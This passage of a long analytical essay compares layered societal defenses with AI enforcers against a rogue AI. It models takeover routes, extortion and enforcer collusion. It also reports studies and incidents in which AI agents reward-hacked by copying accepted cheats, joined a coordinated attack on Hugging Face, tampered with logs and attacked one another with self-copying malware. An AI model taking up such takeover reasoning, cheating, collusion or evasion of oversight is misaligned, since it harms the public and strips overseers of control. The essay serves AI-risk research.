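where *D* is the enforcer's strength, *A* is the attacker's, and *m* sets how decisive an advantage is. If the two sides are equally strong, each has a 50% chance, whatever *m* is. The table gives the enforcer's chance for three illustrative values of *m*.

| Attacker's strength compared with the enforcer's | *m* = 1 | *m* = 3 | *m* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 50% | 50% |
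| 1.5 times | 40% | 23% | 2% |
| 2 times | 33% | 11% | 0.1% |
| 3 times | 25% | 4% | Less than 0.01% |

When *m* is 1, the enforcer fails gradually, and it wins a quarter of the time even against an attacker three times as strong. When *m* is 10, it fails suddenly, because an attacker that is 50% stronger almost always wins. The middle column is a guess at an intermediate case. Nobody has measured *m* for fights between AIs, and the outcome depends on it more than on anything else in the model.

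Luck and hidden information should make *m* smaller, because they give the weaker side more chances to win by accident. A long struggle should make *m* larger. An enforcer with a 40% chance of winning each skirmish has only about a 2% chance of winning a majority of 101 independent skirmishes. A campaign across thousands of servers may therefore favor the stronger AI much more than a single raid on a data center would.

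Another assumption is that the two sides fight only once. If the enforcer survives each defeat and can fight ten times, with an independent 11% chance of winning each time, it has a 69% chance of winning at least once. If the first defeat destroys it, its chance stays at 11%.

Using the model with a lag in months requires assuming how fast strength grows. If *m* is 3 and strength doubles every six months, the enforcer has a 26% chance with a three-month lag, 11% with a six-month lag, and 1.5% with a one-year lag. If strength instead doubles every three months, a six-month lag is enough to reduce the chance to 1.5%.

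### Numbers against skill

Lanchester's square law, which the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published during the First World War, models the fighting itself. He assumed that every fighter can fire at any enemy, so each side loses fighters at a rate proportional to the size of the other. If the fighters on both sides are equally good and the attacker is larger, it wins with

√(*A*² − *D*²)

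fighters left. Suppose 2,000 copies of a rogue AI fight 1,000 copies of an enforcer. The enforcer loses every copy, while the attacker keeps 1,732, or 87%. The model leaves no room for luck, so the weaker side always loses, and protection collapses as soon as the attacker pulls ahead.

Under the same law, enforcers can make up for lower skill with a modest advantage in numbers. A side's fighting strength is the quality of its fighters times the square of their number, so an enforcer whose copies are a quarter as effective as the attacker's needs only twice as many to match it. Vermeer's hunter/killer AI might be able to run that many copies if its owners gave it whole data centers.

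Pooling enforcers also helps. If three companies each run 1,000 enforcers and 2,000 equally good attackers take them on one company at a time, the attackers beat all three and have 1,000 copies left. If the enforcers fight together, they win and about 2,236 of the 3,000 survive. This is a strong reason to settle in advance how separately owned enforcers would work together.

But the square law may overstate the value of numbers for AIs that fight through software. A thousand copies trying to break into one server might all try the same things, and adding another thousand would then achieve little. If each copy can engage only one opponent at a time, strength is quality times number, rather than quality times number squared. The 2,000 attackers then finish with 50% of their force instead of 87%, and the enforcer that is a quarter as effective needs four times as many copies. If none of the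 enforcer's copies had the skill to find the attacker, adding more would not help.

### Barriers in layers

An attacker usually has to get past several barriers. Safety engineers compare them to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes, which protect people as long as the holes don't line up. If the attacker has a chance *b* of getting through each of *n* independent layers, its chance of getting through them all is

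*b*^*n*

An attacker with a 50% chance of getting past each of five layers gets past all five 3% of the time. At 80% per layer, the attacker gets through 33% of the time, so the five layers together still stop two-thirds of attacks even though each stops only a fifth. At 95% per layer, the attacker gets through 77% of the time.

These figures can't be compared directly with those for the enforcer, because nobody knows how much stronger an attacker has to become to raise its chance of getting past each layer from 50% to 80%. It might take a small improvement at one layer and an enormous one at another.

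The result also depends heavily on independence. Let *c* be the chance of a common-cause failure, such as a flaw in software that all five layers use. The attacker's overall chance is then

*c* + (1 − *c*) × *b*^*n*

With *c* at 20% and *b*, the chance of getting past each layer, at 50%, the attacker has about a 23% chance of getting through all five layers, compared with 3% if the layers shared no flaw. A sixth layer with the same shared flaw would lower this only to 21%, so defenders would do better to build one of the existing layers differently. A more capable attacker would also find shared flaws more easily, so *c* would probably rise along with *b*.

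### One open route is enough

The calculation so far covers only one line of attack. The analysis with the story of LogiCore-7, the logistics AI that hid copies of itself, also contains a "single domain theorem", under which an attacker that can win in one domain sufficient for a takeover defeats the whole defense. For example, an AI might escape, persuade someone to copy it onto a computer connected to a weapon of mass destruction, fire the weapon once, and threaten to fire again unless people obey. Excellent air filters and verified software elsewhere would not stop it.

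The theorem follows almost directly from the definition of "sufficient". Nobody knows how many sufficient routes there are. The table shows the attacker's chance of winning if there are 20, each behind its own independent layers, and the attacker can try them all.

| Chance of getting through each layer | One route, five layers | 20 routes, five layers each | 20 routes, ten layers each |
|---|---|---|---|
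| 30% | 0.2% | 5% | 0.01% |
| 40% | 1% | 19% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 3% | 47% | 2% |
| 60% | 8% | 80% | 11% |
| 70% | 17% | 97% | 44% |
| 80% | 33% | Over 99.9% | 90% |

If each of 20 routes has five layers of defense, an attacker whose chance of getting through each layer rises from 30% to 70% goes from probably failing to almost certainly succeeding. Hardening can therefore also fail suddenly, even though no single layer does. Doubling the number of layers delays this failure but doesn't prevent it. If defenders overlook one route entirely, the layers on the other 19 won't stop an attacker that finds it.

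Although independent layers on a single route help the defenders, independent routes help the attacker, because each one is another chance to get through. If all 20 routes ran through the same five layers, an attacker that failed once would fail everywhere, and its chance of success would stay at 3%. This is one reason to protect a few bottlenecks that many attacks need, such as the supply of synthetic DNA.

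The assumption that the attacker can try every route is just as important. Suppose the attacker has a 50% chance of getting through each layer, and an enforcer has a 20% chance of removing the attacker after each failed attempt. The attacker's chance of winning on at least one of the 20 routes then falls from 47% to 14%. If the enforcer is badly outmatched and has only a 1% chance of removing the attacker each time, the attacker's chance of winning is 43%, close to the 47% it would have with no enforcer.

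The number of routes also depends on which outcome the defenses are meant to prevent. An AI could probably take control in more ways than it could kill everyone, since it could gain power through persuasion, money or blackmail without harming many people. If only five of the 20 routes led to extinction, an attacker with a 50% chance of getting through each layer would have a 15% chance of succeeding on at least one of those five. The same defenses would then be much better at preventing extinction than at preventing a takeover.

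### A barrier that stays flat

In all these examples, a strong enough attacker gets through every layer. That needn't be true of a barrier that rests on a physical or mathematical limit, such as a one-time pad or a pump too small to deliver a harmful dose. The attacker's chance of getting through such a barrier depends on whether the limit applies, and once the attacker has found every mistake the builders made, more skill can't improve that chance.

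Suppose one of the five layers on a route is of this kind, and there is a 2% chance that its builders made a mistake that lets an attacker through. Even an attacker that always beats the other four layers then has at most a 2% chance of getting through all five. As the attacker's skill increases, its chance of success would rise to 2% and stay there, whereas with only ordinary layers it would climb to 100%.

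If all 20 routes had such a barrier, and the barriers' mistakes were independent, the most skillful attacker possible would have only a 33% chance of winning. But if 19 had one and the last had only ordinary layers, that attacker would be certain to win. A route that depends on persuading people probably can't have such a barrier along its whole length, because there is no known limit on how persuasive an AI can be.

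The 2% is the least certain number here. Builders can check a small lock or a short proof more thoroughly than a whole power station.

### When both sides get stronger

In the models above, the defense stays fixed while the attacker improves. In practice AI will probably make both sides stronger, and Garfinkel and Dafoe study how the offense-defense balance changes as both invest more. Many earlier definitions of this balance relied on a fixed spending ratio, so an attacker who needs three million dollars to overcome a one-million-dollar defense would need six million to overcome a two-million-dollar one. Garfinkel and Dafoe show that the ratio can change with the amount spent.

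A border wall is one example. A wall along half the border does little good if the attacker can go around it, so a wall along the whole border is much more than twice as effective. France's Maginot Line did not cover the Belgian border, apparently in part because of the cost, and Germany took advantage of the gap when it invaded in 1940. If both sides had had twice the resources, the defense might have done notably better.

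Their model of software flaws works in the same way. A system has *N* flaws. The attacker searches with effort *A* and the defender with effort *D*, where one unit of effort finds one flaw on average. The searches are independent, and the defender fixes whatever it finds. As long as neither side has found everything, the expected number of flaws that the attacker knows and the defender doesn't is

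*A* × (*N* − *D*) / *N*

The table applies this to a system with 100 flaws.

| Defender's effort | Flaws left for an attacker that makes the same effort | Effort an attacker needs to expect one usable flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 1.1 |
| 50 | 25 | 2 |
| 90 | 9 | 10 |
| 99 | 1 | 100 |
| 100 | 0 | No effort is enough |

At first, more investment by both sides helps the attacker, since the two sides mostly find different flaws. Later it helps the defender, who begins to run out of flaws to fix. In the last column, a defender that has found half the flaws can lose to an attacker that puts in one twenty-fifth as much effort. Even an outmatched defender is safe once it has found all the flaws, but finding nearly all of them gives much less protection.

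Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in a model of a ground invasion. The front has ten points, at most one unit of troops fits at each, and the attacker needs more than twice the defender's force at a point to break through. If both armies have one unit, 0.8 of a unit gets through. If both have two, 1.2 units get through. If both have five, none do, and doubling the attacker's army to ten wouldn't help because it still couldn't put more than one unit at any point.

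The software model depends heavily on a few assumptions. It assumes that no new flaws appear during the search, although developers keep adding code, and that both sides can find every flaw if they work hard enough. If a smarter attacker can recognize 20 kinds of flaw that the defender can't, those flaws stay open however hard the defender searches. But defenders benefit when the two sides tend to find the same flaws, which might happen if they use similar AI tools.

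*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) observes that if companies don't invest in defense, any investment by attackers gives the attackers an advantage. In the table, such a company stays in or above the top row while the attackers move down.

Whether defense is improving also depends on what one counts. According to *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), people use "offense-defense balance" for several things, including the incentive to attack, the extent of the damage, and the difficulty of attacking. The model counts undiscovered flaws. A fall from nine to one would look like good progress by that measure, but it might not make a takeover much less likely if the remaining flaw is in a system the attacker needs.

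### Where more investment keeps helping the attacker

Garfinkel and Dafoe identify four conditions that together are enough to produce this shift from offense to defense. First, fully covering a point must stop nearly all attacks there. Second, the defender must be able to cover every point fully with enough investment. Third, the attacker must be able to exploit gaps in coverage until the defender has invested that much. Fourth, the attack as a whole must do real harm if it succeeds at any one point, and fail if it succeeds at none.

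Garfinkel and Dafoe argue that missile defense probably breaks the second condition. Suppose 10 missiles approach a ship, the defender fires two interceptors at each, and each interceptor has a 70% chance of hitting. On average, 0.9 missiles get through. If both sides use ten times as many, 9 get through, so the attacker gains even though the ratio of interceptors to missiles hasn't changed. The defender can't just keep adding interceptors, because they would get in one another's way. Garfinkel and Dafoe think a swarm of defensive drones might do better, since drones can hover and coordinate, but they are far from certain.

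Patching software resembles the wall, because a patched flaw stays patched and the list of flaws in a program is finite. Hunting down copies of a rogue AI looks more like missile defense. If enforcers disable 99% of 1,000 copies, about 10 survive. If the numbers of copies and enforcers both grow tenfold, about 100 survive.

The enforcers could still reach full coverage if the rogue AI could run only in large data centers, but probably not if it could run on ordinary computers.

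## The case that hardening fails more gradually

A strong enough attacker can get past layers of barriers as well as beat an AI enforcer. The case for hardening is that people who are badly outmatched would still be better off with barriers. It has four premises:

1. Once an attacker beats an enforcer, nothing stands between it and the people the enforcer was protecting.
2. Barriers fail separately, so an attacker that gets past one still faces the others.
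3. The barriers that still work save lives or slow the attack.
4. If an attack is very likely to fail at least partly, an AI that already holds a strong position won't risk it.

The last two come from *My response to AI 2027*. Buterin accepts that a full biological war with a superintelligence would be extremely dangerous and that people wouldn't win it cleanly, but he doesn't think they need to. In the AI 2027 scenario, the AI is already covering prairies and icecaps with factories when it releases its germs. Buterin argues that a high chance of even partial failure would strongly discourage an AI in that position from attacking.

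Buterin's three preconditions for stopping disease apply here too. Physical security must be under local control, and the attacker must not be able to hack every defense at once or control the information people rely on. He thinks physical security may or may not be under local control, since governments might get lazy and all depend on one contractor, such as Palantir. This precondition also involves guards of some kind, because he counts defense against drones as part of physical security.

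Kokotajlo (2025), replying to the essay in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agreed that relying entirely on one dominant AI would be a mistake and that slower progress would leave more room for defenses. But he doubted that the precondition about information would be met. Buterin would settle for giving politicians, civil servants and programmers good AI tools for spotting manipulation. Kokotajlo objected that in his scenario no rival company has AIs that are both trustworthy and nearly as capable as the manipulator.

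### After an enforcer loses

An enforcer's defeat leaves people unprotected only if they had no other enforcers or defenses. A government could have several enforcers. In the discussion under Kokotajlo's post, Lukas Finnveden finds it plausible that a government would buy military AI from more than one company, so that different AIs would run different units. Unlike a filter, an enforcer that loses might also withdraw, work out what went wrong and return with a new method.

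However, an attacker can gain computing power by beating an enforcer, while it gains nothing by breaking an air filter. Suppose an attacker with 1,500 units of computing power faces three enforcers in turn, each with 1,000, and a single win by any of them ends the threat. If strength is proportional to computing power, the middle version of the earlier contest model gives each enforcer a 23% chance of winning and all three together a 54% chance. If the attacker takes over the computers of every enforcer it beats, it faces the second with 2,500 units and the third with 3,500, and the chance that any of them wins falls to 29%.

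If an attacker can take over the computers of the enforcers it defeats, each defeat makes the next more likely. Several enforcers could therefore fail gradually if they keep their computers out of the attacker's reach, for instance by wiping them before retreating.

### Barriers with the same weak point

Suppose 20 cities each protect their water and disease sensors with software that an attacker has a 10% chance of breaking. On average, the attacker breaks into two cities. If all 20 use unrelated software, the chance that every city falls is one in 100 billion billion. If they all buy the same product, the average is still two, but there is a 10% chance that all 20 fall. Whether barriers fail separately therefore depends on whether cities buy unrelated software.

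Barriers can also share a weakness without sharing any software. Air filters, ultraviolet lamps, water pumps and vaccine refrigerators all stop when the power fails. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, applies Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents" to AI. Perrow argued that in complex systems whose parts depend closely on one another, failures combine in ways nobody foresaw, so some accidents are inevitable however good the safety devices are. Jackson expects AI agents, which act quickly and unpredictably, to cause more of these accidents. He writes mostly about accidents, but a rogue AI could deliberately search for the same hidden connections.

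A rogue AI could also attack in several ways at once. Viliam, another commenter on Kokotajlo's post, imagines an AI that releases a virus, poisons the drinking water, turns household appliances against their owners and sends drones after the survivors. These attacks would make one another worse. For example, a family staying home to avoid the virus would have to go out for water if the tap water were poisoned.

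The best reply is that people can deliberately vary their barriers. They can buy from several suppliers, give important equipment its own power source, and use mechanical parts where software isn't necessary. Buterin clearly has this in mind, since even his science-fiction suggestion that people could replace their bodies with robots includes backups in a different brand of robot on Mars.

Variety would probably let more small attacks through, though. If the 20 cities pooled their money, they might get one thoroughly checked program with only a 0.1% chance of a fatal flaw. On average they would lose far fewer cities than with 20 mediocre programs, but if the shared program did have a fatal flaw, they would lose all 20. People who mainly want to prevent extinction should therefore still prefer variety.

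### A hacking-proof grid and a robot army

Kokotajlo accepts that Buterin's countermeasures could prevent a sudden defeat but doesn't think they could stop the AI from winning the war. Even if France had a power grid and a network that a superintelligence couldn't hack, it would still have to beat the AI's military, a huge force of robots and drones built in both the United States and China. Similarly, Ukraine's hardened grid didn't stop Russian troops from occupying the Zaporizhzhia nuclear station.

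Preventing the knockout still matters, because it gives people time to respond. Whether that time helps them depends on which side uses it better. If the attacker's army doubles every three months and the defenders' forces double every six, a year's delay multiplies the attacker's army by 16 and the defenders' forces by only 4, so the defenders would have done better to fight at once. Delay helps the defenders if the attacker is short of something it can't quickly make, or if they can use the time to find and switch off the attacker's data centers.

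Kokotajlo fears that well-behaved AIs six months behind the attacker would lose. Tom Davidson replied that installing defenses and taking over the world would each take years, so a six-month delay seems fine. His reply is good for filters and wiring, which don't have to be the best in the world to work, but weaker for anything that has to outfight the attacker.

*John Clark Levin's Shortform* gives a reason to doubt that half-broken defenses leave people half protected. Hospitals, factories and armies keep deaths low until they are overwhelmed, and then deaths can suddenly rise more than tenfold. Levin compares this to airliner accidents. Most kill nobody, but roughly half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, and few kill a middling share. He therefore puts only an 8% chance on a superintelligence killing between 1% and 99% of people.

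Most of Levin's examples are defenses that people have to maintain. Filters clog and stored food runs out, so if nobody could maintain them, many barriers would fail gradually for a few months and then quickly. Some defenses last without upkeep. For example, a pump too small to deliver a harmful dose of chlorine stays too small even if every hospital closes.

Barriers that survive could even make a takeover bloodier. According to Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, a less powerful AI would probably kill a larger share of people, because it would find it harder to take over or keep power without doing so. Secure networks and a loyal army might therefore push an AI from a quiet takeover toward mass killing. Clean air and safe water have the opposite effect because they make people harder to kill, so anyone who hardens institutions against a takeover should also protect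 people's bodies.

### Deterring an AI that already has power

Buterin's argument about deterrence depends on how much a partial failure would cost the AI. The earlier rule for when an AI attacks still applies if *S* is the value of its present position and a partly failed attack leaves it with *F*. An attack with probability *p* of complete success is then worth trying when

*p* > (*S* − *F*) / (1 − *F*)

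An AI in a strong position might have an *S* of 0.9. If a partial failure would leave it with nothing, it needs a 90% chance of complete success before it attacks. If it would keep most of its factories and end up at 0.8, a 50% chance is enough.

Barriers reduce *p* but do little to reduce *F*. Reducing *F* requires somebody who can take away the AI's factories and computers after the attack fails, whether by sending in an army or enforcers or by cutting the power. A hardened population that could survive an attack but not respond in this way would therefore deter very little.

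An AI might also be patient. The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* argues that an AI that has gained control can take as long as it likes to carry out its plans. Before then, it might wait for a better chance to attack. Waiting gives people time to improve their defenses, so deterrence that only postpones an attack is still worth having. But if the AI gains wealth and influence every year without attacking, people may gradually lose control even though they stay alive.

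Extortion is harder to answer, because the AI doesn't have to kill many people. The same article points out that the Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people, about 0.01% of the country's 9 million inhabitants. The same share of today's world population is roughly a million people. The comparison is loose, because the Dutch army was already losing, Germany was threatening to bomb Utrecht next, and the Dutch government kept fighting from London. Even so, barriers that reduced deaths from a billion to a million might not stop people from giving in.

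Local authorities, as Buterin describes them, offer the best defense against extortion. One Dutch general could surrender nearly the whole army, but if hundreds of cities controlled their own defenses, a rogue AI would have to coerce each of them, and the better protected ones could refuse. Barriers would also limit the harm the AI could do to a city that refused.

AIs with little to lose are harder to deter, but most of them are weak, so the barriers have a good chance of stopping them. The dangerous case is a strong AI that learns people plan to shut it down next month, because its powerful position is then worth little to it.

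### Attackers that change weapons

An AI that has given up on germs may try something else. Missile defense is the usual example of an attacker adapting to a barrier, though it fits only partly. American work on decoys sped up in 1961, alongside new intelligence about Soviet missile defenses, according to CSIS's *Countermeasures, Penetration Aids, and Missile Defense*. But Ruchonnet (1976), in *MIRV*, a declassified history from the Livermore weapons laboratory, names two main reasons for putting several separately aimed warheads on one missile: getting through Soviet defenses and covering a growing list of targets.

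Officials at the time contradicted one another. Krepon's *Why MIRV?* quotes Defense Secretary James Schlesinger telling senators in 1974 that the United States would not deploy separately aimed warheads if the Soviet Union had no missile defenses. Five years earlier, the strategist Albert Wohlstetter had testified that these warheads were a response to dispersed targets, and that the answer to missile defenses was a simpler design whose warheads couldn't be aimed separately.

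Missile defense was therefore one of several causes of multiple-warhead missiles, but the outcome was still bad for the defenders. Ruchonnet found that a country could strengthen its position more cheaply by adding warheads than by building defenses. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defenses in 1972, but the weapon those defenses had helped provoke outlasted them, and by 1976 the Soviet Union was putting multiple warheads on its own new missiles.

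The Americans took about eight years to get from the idea to a working missile. A general AI might switch methods much faster, and it would have more of them to choose from. Buterin says his arguments about disease don't cover mosquito-sized killer drones or mirror life, meaning organisms built from mirror-image versions of the usual molecules. He doubts that either could produce a sudden, clean victory. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer describes a slower method, releasing a few hundred megatons of the most potent greenhouse gases. That amount, less than the weight of plastic people make each year, would make the whole Earth uninhabitable, and air filters would not help.

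If people have 100 units of money to spend and know of ten kinds of attack the AI could switch between, they can put ten units into barriers against each. The AI can then choose the kind where ten units buy the least protection, or find an eleventh. If people spend the 100 units on enforcers instead, they can send every enforcer after the AI, whatever weapon it chooses.

An AI blocked from one attack may switch to another. Defenders can partly address this by favoring barriers that help against many attacks, such as stored food, local power and scattered spare parts, which are useful after a plague, a cyberattack or a war. Defenders can also begin by blocking the attacks that could kill the most people before anyone can respond. An AI that has to replace a three-day plague with a ten-year chemical program loses the advantage of surprise, and somebody may notice the factories. But noticing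 them protects people only if someone can shut them down, so barriers work much better against switching when there is also something like an enforcer.

### Three attacks on equal budgets

Two hypothetical worlds have spent the same amount, one entirely on barriers and the other entirely on AI enforcers. Both face an attacker twice as strong as the second world's enforcers, so the enforcers have an 11% chance of winning a single fight in the middle version of the contest model.

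In a sudden pandemic, the attacker secretly infects 100,000 people with a germ about as contagious as the original COVID-19 virus. The enforcers have one chance to stop the release, and they fail 89% of the time. When they fail, the germ spreads without further help from the AI and infects about 94% of the population in a simple model with no immunity. If the other world has Buterin's air cleaning, rapid testing and immune boosts covering three-quarters of contacts, the outbreak dies out after about 200,000 infections, even though nobody stopped the release. Even with a 50% chance of failing completely, the barriers would save more people on average than the enforcers.

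If a germ were as contagious as measles, the same barriers would still let it infect almost nine people in ten. Such a germ may be plausible, since Bengio and colleagues cite a study that suggests attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity, and warn that AI research meant for defense could help attackers further. Hardening does better at keeping people alive in a sudden pandemic, but only up to a certain level of contagiousness. It also helps people keep control, because governments and utilities keep working. In AI 2027, however, the AI was already in charge when it released the germs.

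A slow military build-up favors the enforcers. Suppose an AI starts with 10 armed robots and doubles their number every six months. It passes 1,000 after about three years and four months. An enforcer that can destroy 1,000 robots has that long to notice the build-up and act, and an enforcer half as strong has only six months less. Protection therefore declines gradually as the enforcer gets weaker, provided it acts early. An enforcer of any strength can't win if it waits until the AI has more robots than it can destroy.

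Barriers such as hardware permits for robots would slow the build-up, but the AI could make robots without permits. In Kokotajlo's comparison with murder, society hunts down murderers because it can't put everyone in body armor. It also can't armor every town against an army.

Defeating the army would also help protect people from what the AI might do after winning. Redwood Research roughly guesses that an AI takeover would have a 25% chance of causing extinction, and that about 15 of those 25 percentage points come from industrial growth after the AI has won, for example if its factories heated the planet until the oceans boiled. Barriers that protected people during the war would be little help against that. But the enforcers need permission to act. In AI 2027, the government trusts the AI and wants the army, so an enforcer would have to oppose its own government.

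A weapon based on unknown science is the hardest to defend against. Abram Demski, another commenter, thinks a superintelligence would probably find a better way to kill people than any humans can devise. Barriers against particular weapons would then be useless, but general ones might still work. In Hiroshima, a man survived in the basement of a concrete building about 170 meters from the point below the explosion, although nobody had designed the building to withstand an atomic bomb. The size of the human population also helps. Vermeer notes that a germ that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually rebuild the population.

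An enforcer doesn't have to understand the weapon if it can find the AI building it. It may not recognize the research as dangerous, but it could still watch for unexplained purchases of chips, energy or laboratory equipment. A friendly AI might also invent a defense in time. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants aligned AI to secure infrastructure, guard against rogue agents in real time and "invent entirely new protective measures" (quoted in Willison 2026). But if the attacker is well ahead in science, its weapon will probably be ready before the defense.

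| Attack | Better for survival | Better for control |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden pandemic | Hardening, unless the germ is extremely contagious | Hardening, by a smaller margin |
| Slow military build-up | Enforcers, if they act early | Enforcers, if they act early |
| Weapon from unknown science | Enforcers before its use, general-purpose barriers after | Enforcers, but with poor odds |

### Where the argument holds

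The argument is strongest for keeping people alive through a sudden attack of a kind they have prepared for. The attacker's greater intelligence or speed doesn't matter much in that case, provided that the barriers don't share a single weak point and people can maintain them until the danger passes. The argument is much weaker for keeping people in control, because an AI can gain power through patience, extortion or a large army while every filter and power station keeps working. Buterin's deterrent also needs someone who can retaliate, so it doesn't support relying on barriers alone.

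The barriers would also have to be in place before the attack. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, asked on the same page why nobody had already built an AI to talk people out of delusions that other AIs had encouraged. He suggested that such an AI should have existed before the problem arose if defenses reliably kept up with new dangers. Installing air filters in every school would take far longer than building that software.

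Buterin says defense is unrealistic if one actor gets very far ahead of everyone else. Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, has since proposed a way to avoid that. Its *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, recommends that the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. In an interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo said that other companies and countries should be able to catch up with the leaders in the meantime. The delay would give people more than a decade to install barriers and make it less likely that one AI gets far ahead of the rest. Even so, Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe under the plan, and the group puts the chance of anything like the plan happening at only 5 to 20%.

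## Whether the protecting AIs can be trusted

An enforcer that can beat a rogue AI might use the same strength against the people it protects. Carlsmith discusses the hypothesis that only a superintelligent AI can stop another superintelligent AI from taking over, which he finds worryingly plausible but not certain. If it is true, this danger is hard to avoid, because people need superintelligent protectors, and those protectors could work together to take over. Adding more of them doesn't remove the danger, because a larger group is also better able to overpower people. The risk depends heavily on whether the AIs would cooperate against people or keep one another in check.

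### Whether AIs would side with one another

Lukas Finnveden and Tom Davidson debated whether the protecting AIs could be trusted under Kokotajlo's post on Buterin's essay. Finnveden worried that AIs from different companies could all turn out misaligned, even if their developers trained them in entirely different ways. They might then overthrow people together and divide the gains. Davidson asked why they would side with one another rather than with some group of people. If even one of them sided with people, it could inform on the others.

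Another commenter, GideonF, imagined three misaligned AIs. If they took over together, each might get a third of everything, so one of them could do better by helping people defeat the other two in exchange for 80%. In practice neither outcome is certain. Let *p* be the chance that a takeover by *N* AIs succeeds, after which they split the gains equally. Let *t* be the chance that people believe an informer and keep their promise to it. If the AI values resources in proportion to their amount, informing is better when the share people offer is more than

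*p* / (*t* × *N*)

With *p* at 80% and *t* at 50%, people would have to offer more than 53% to one of three AIs, but only 16% to one of ten and 1.6% to one of a hundred. An AI that cares little about resources beyond a certain amount would accept far less.

Finnveden favors offering AIs deals but doubts that they would reliably prevent a takeover. He puts the chance that people would credibly offer AIs a large share of all future resources below 50%, even if such an offer would prevent a takeover. Giving away that much would also be a serious loss in itself. Davidson replied that a smaller offer is realistic because only a few people, not all of humanity, have to agree to a deal.

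They also disagreed about whose promises an AI would believe. Davidson argues that people can make deals through legal institutions they have their own reasons to preserve, while AIs planning a takeover intend to lie and break the law, so they have less reason to trust one another. He compares them to revolutionaries who turn on each other after winning. Finnveden expects the AIs to rely less on promises and to try to ensure that each keeps some bargaining power after the takeover. He also thinks a few people would struggle to give an AI comparable security without a government's help, because others could later take back any rights it received. Thane Ruthenis, another commenter, thinks people could never enforce a deal with a superintelligence, which would break it as soon as it no longer needed them.

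An informer also has to be believed. Finnveden thinks that above some level of capability, people probably couldn't judge which AIs were misaligned or which proposals would really leave people in charge. A disloyal AI could exploit this by accusing the loyal ones. Davidson thinks some evidence would be easy to understand, such as a record of an AI trying to copy itself out of its developer's computers. He admits that the conspirators might choose a plot too complicated for an informer to explain, though having to do so would limit their options.

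Davidson eventually accepted that superintelligent AIs would become competent enough to make useful deals, whereas people might not. His argument is more convincing for AIs that people can still check, and for large groups of AIs that decide independently. If ten AIs each have an independent 10% chance of informing, the chance that at least one does is 65%. If all ten are copies of one model and make the same choice, the chance is 10%.

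### Misconduct that spreads

Recent experiments suggest that agents' choices are often far from independent. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 AI agents. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code failed it. The instructions forbade agents to tailor their code to particular test inputs and told them to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if it wrote code that gave the wrong answer the test expected.

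In the first experiment, 7% of agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna cheated when working alone. In teams, 94% cheated when they could see that a teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted the work, compared with 4% when they saw only honest work. Every OpenAI model that Vaid tested was more likely to cheat after seeing an accepted cheat. Seeing just one raised GPT-4.1's cheating rate from 9% to 86% and GPT-5.6 Terra's from 17% to 58%.

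In one experiment, a copy of GPT-5.6 Luna acted somewhat like an enforcer, reviewing the agents' code and accepting or rejecting it. Although this model often cheated as a worker, it approved only 1 of 172 cheats as a reviewer, which is encouraging for the idea of using AIs to police similar AIs. But rejecting the cheats did not stop them from spreading. Of the 172 workers who then saw the cheat, 59 copied it, even though the record marked it as rejected in nearly every case.

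Warnings from honest agents worked better, if they came early. In one experiment, a chat message that named the faulty test and the rule reduced the number of cheaters from 54 of 84 agents to 18. But when a team's record marked the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents still cheated after such a warning. An honest enforcer might therefore have to warn the others before their misconduct has been accepted.

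Vaid also arranged agents in networks of 256. Each agent saw the work of six neighbors, and one planted agent always cheated. Of the agents with a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Restarting agents might limit the spread of cheating. Agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated 70% of the time on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those who hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, it cheated 39% of the time if the first agent had seen an accepted cheat and 32% if it hadn't.

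Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test. A government choosing enforcers could look for a model that behaves like this, but results from one kind of task are a poor basis for choosing one. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than one of OpenAI's models did.

These agents were trying to pass a programming test, not plotting against anyone, and in most of the experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. The study is good evidence that copies of a model can misbehave together even if each usually behaves well alone. It is much weaker evidence about whether enforcers would join a takeover, where they would have far more to gain and would do far more harm.

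A real incident in July 2026 was more serious. OpenAI was testing agents' hacking skills in separate sandboxes (closed-off computing environments). About 1,200 of the agents used an unauthorized message board to help one another cheat, and 700 joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face (Greenblatt, 2026). The agents also tried to tamper with logs, which are among the records people would need to check an enforcer. Anderson reports in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that some agents justified continuing the attack by noting that their peers were taking part. As of late August, he knew of no evidence that any agent had tried to report or stop it.

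The incident supports Finnveden's view that AIs will probably find a way to communicate. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, an account by one of the investigators, reports more than 70,000 messages and files on the main board in less than a week. Agents had set up another board five hours earlier and used several other channels, including two on the open internet. However, OpenAI had switched off its monitoring for these tests and used models less inclined to refuse hacking tasks. Anderson also points out that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat. Much remains uncertain, since *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) involved a total of only six days at OpenAI.

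Agents with different goals may fight instead of conspiring. Anderson describes an experiment in which Anthropic put Claude agents in a shared codebase and told them to convert it to different programming languages. They tried to shut one another down, and some resorted to malware that copied itself. The result gives Davidson some support, because it shows that AIs don't automatically take one another's side. But it suggests that enforcers with different owners might damage one another's systems over a small conflict in their instructions.

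### What loyalty tests can show

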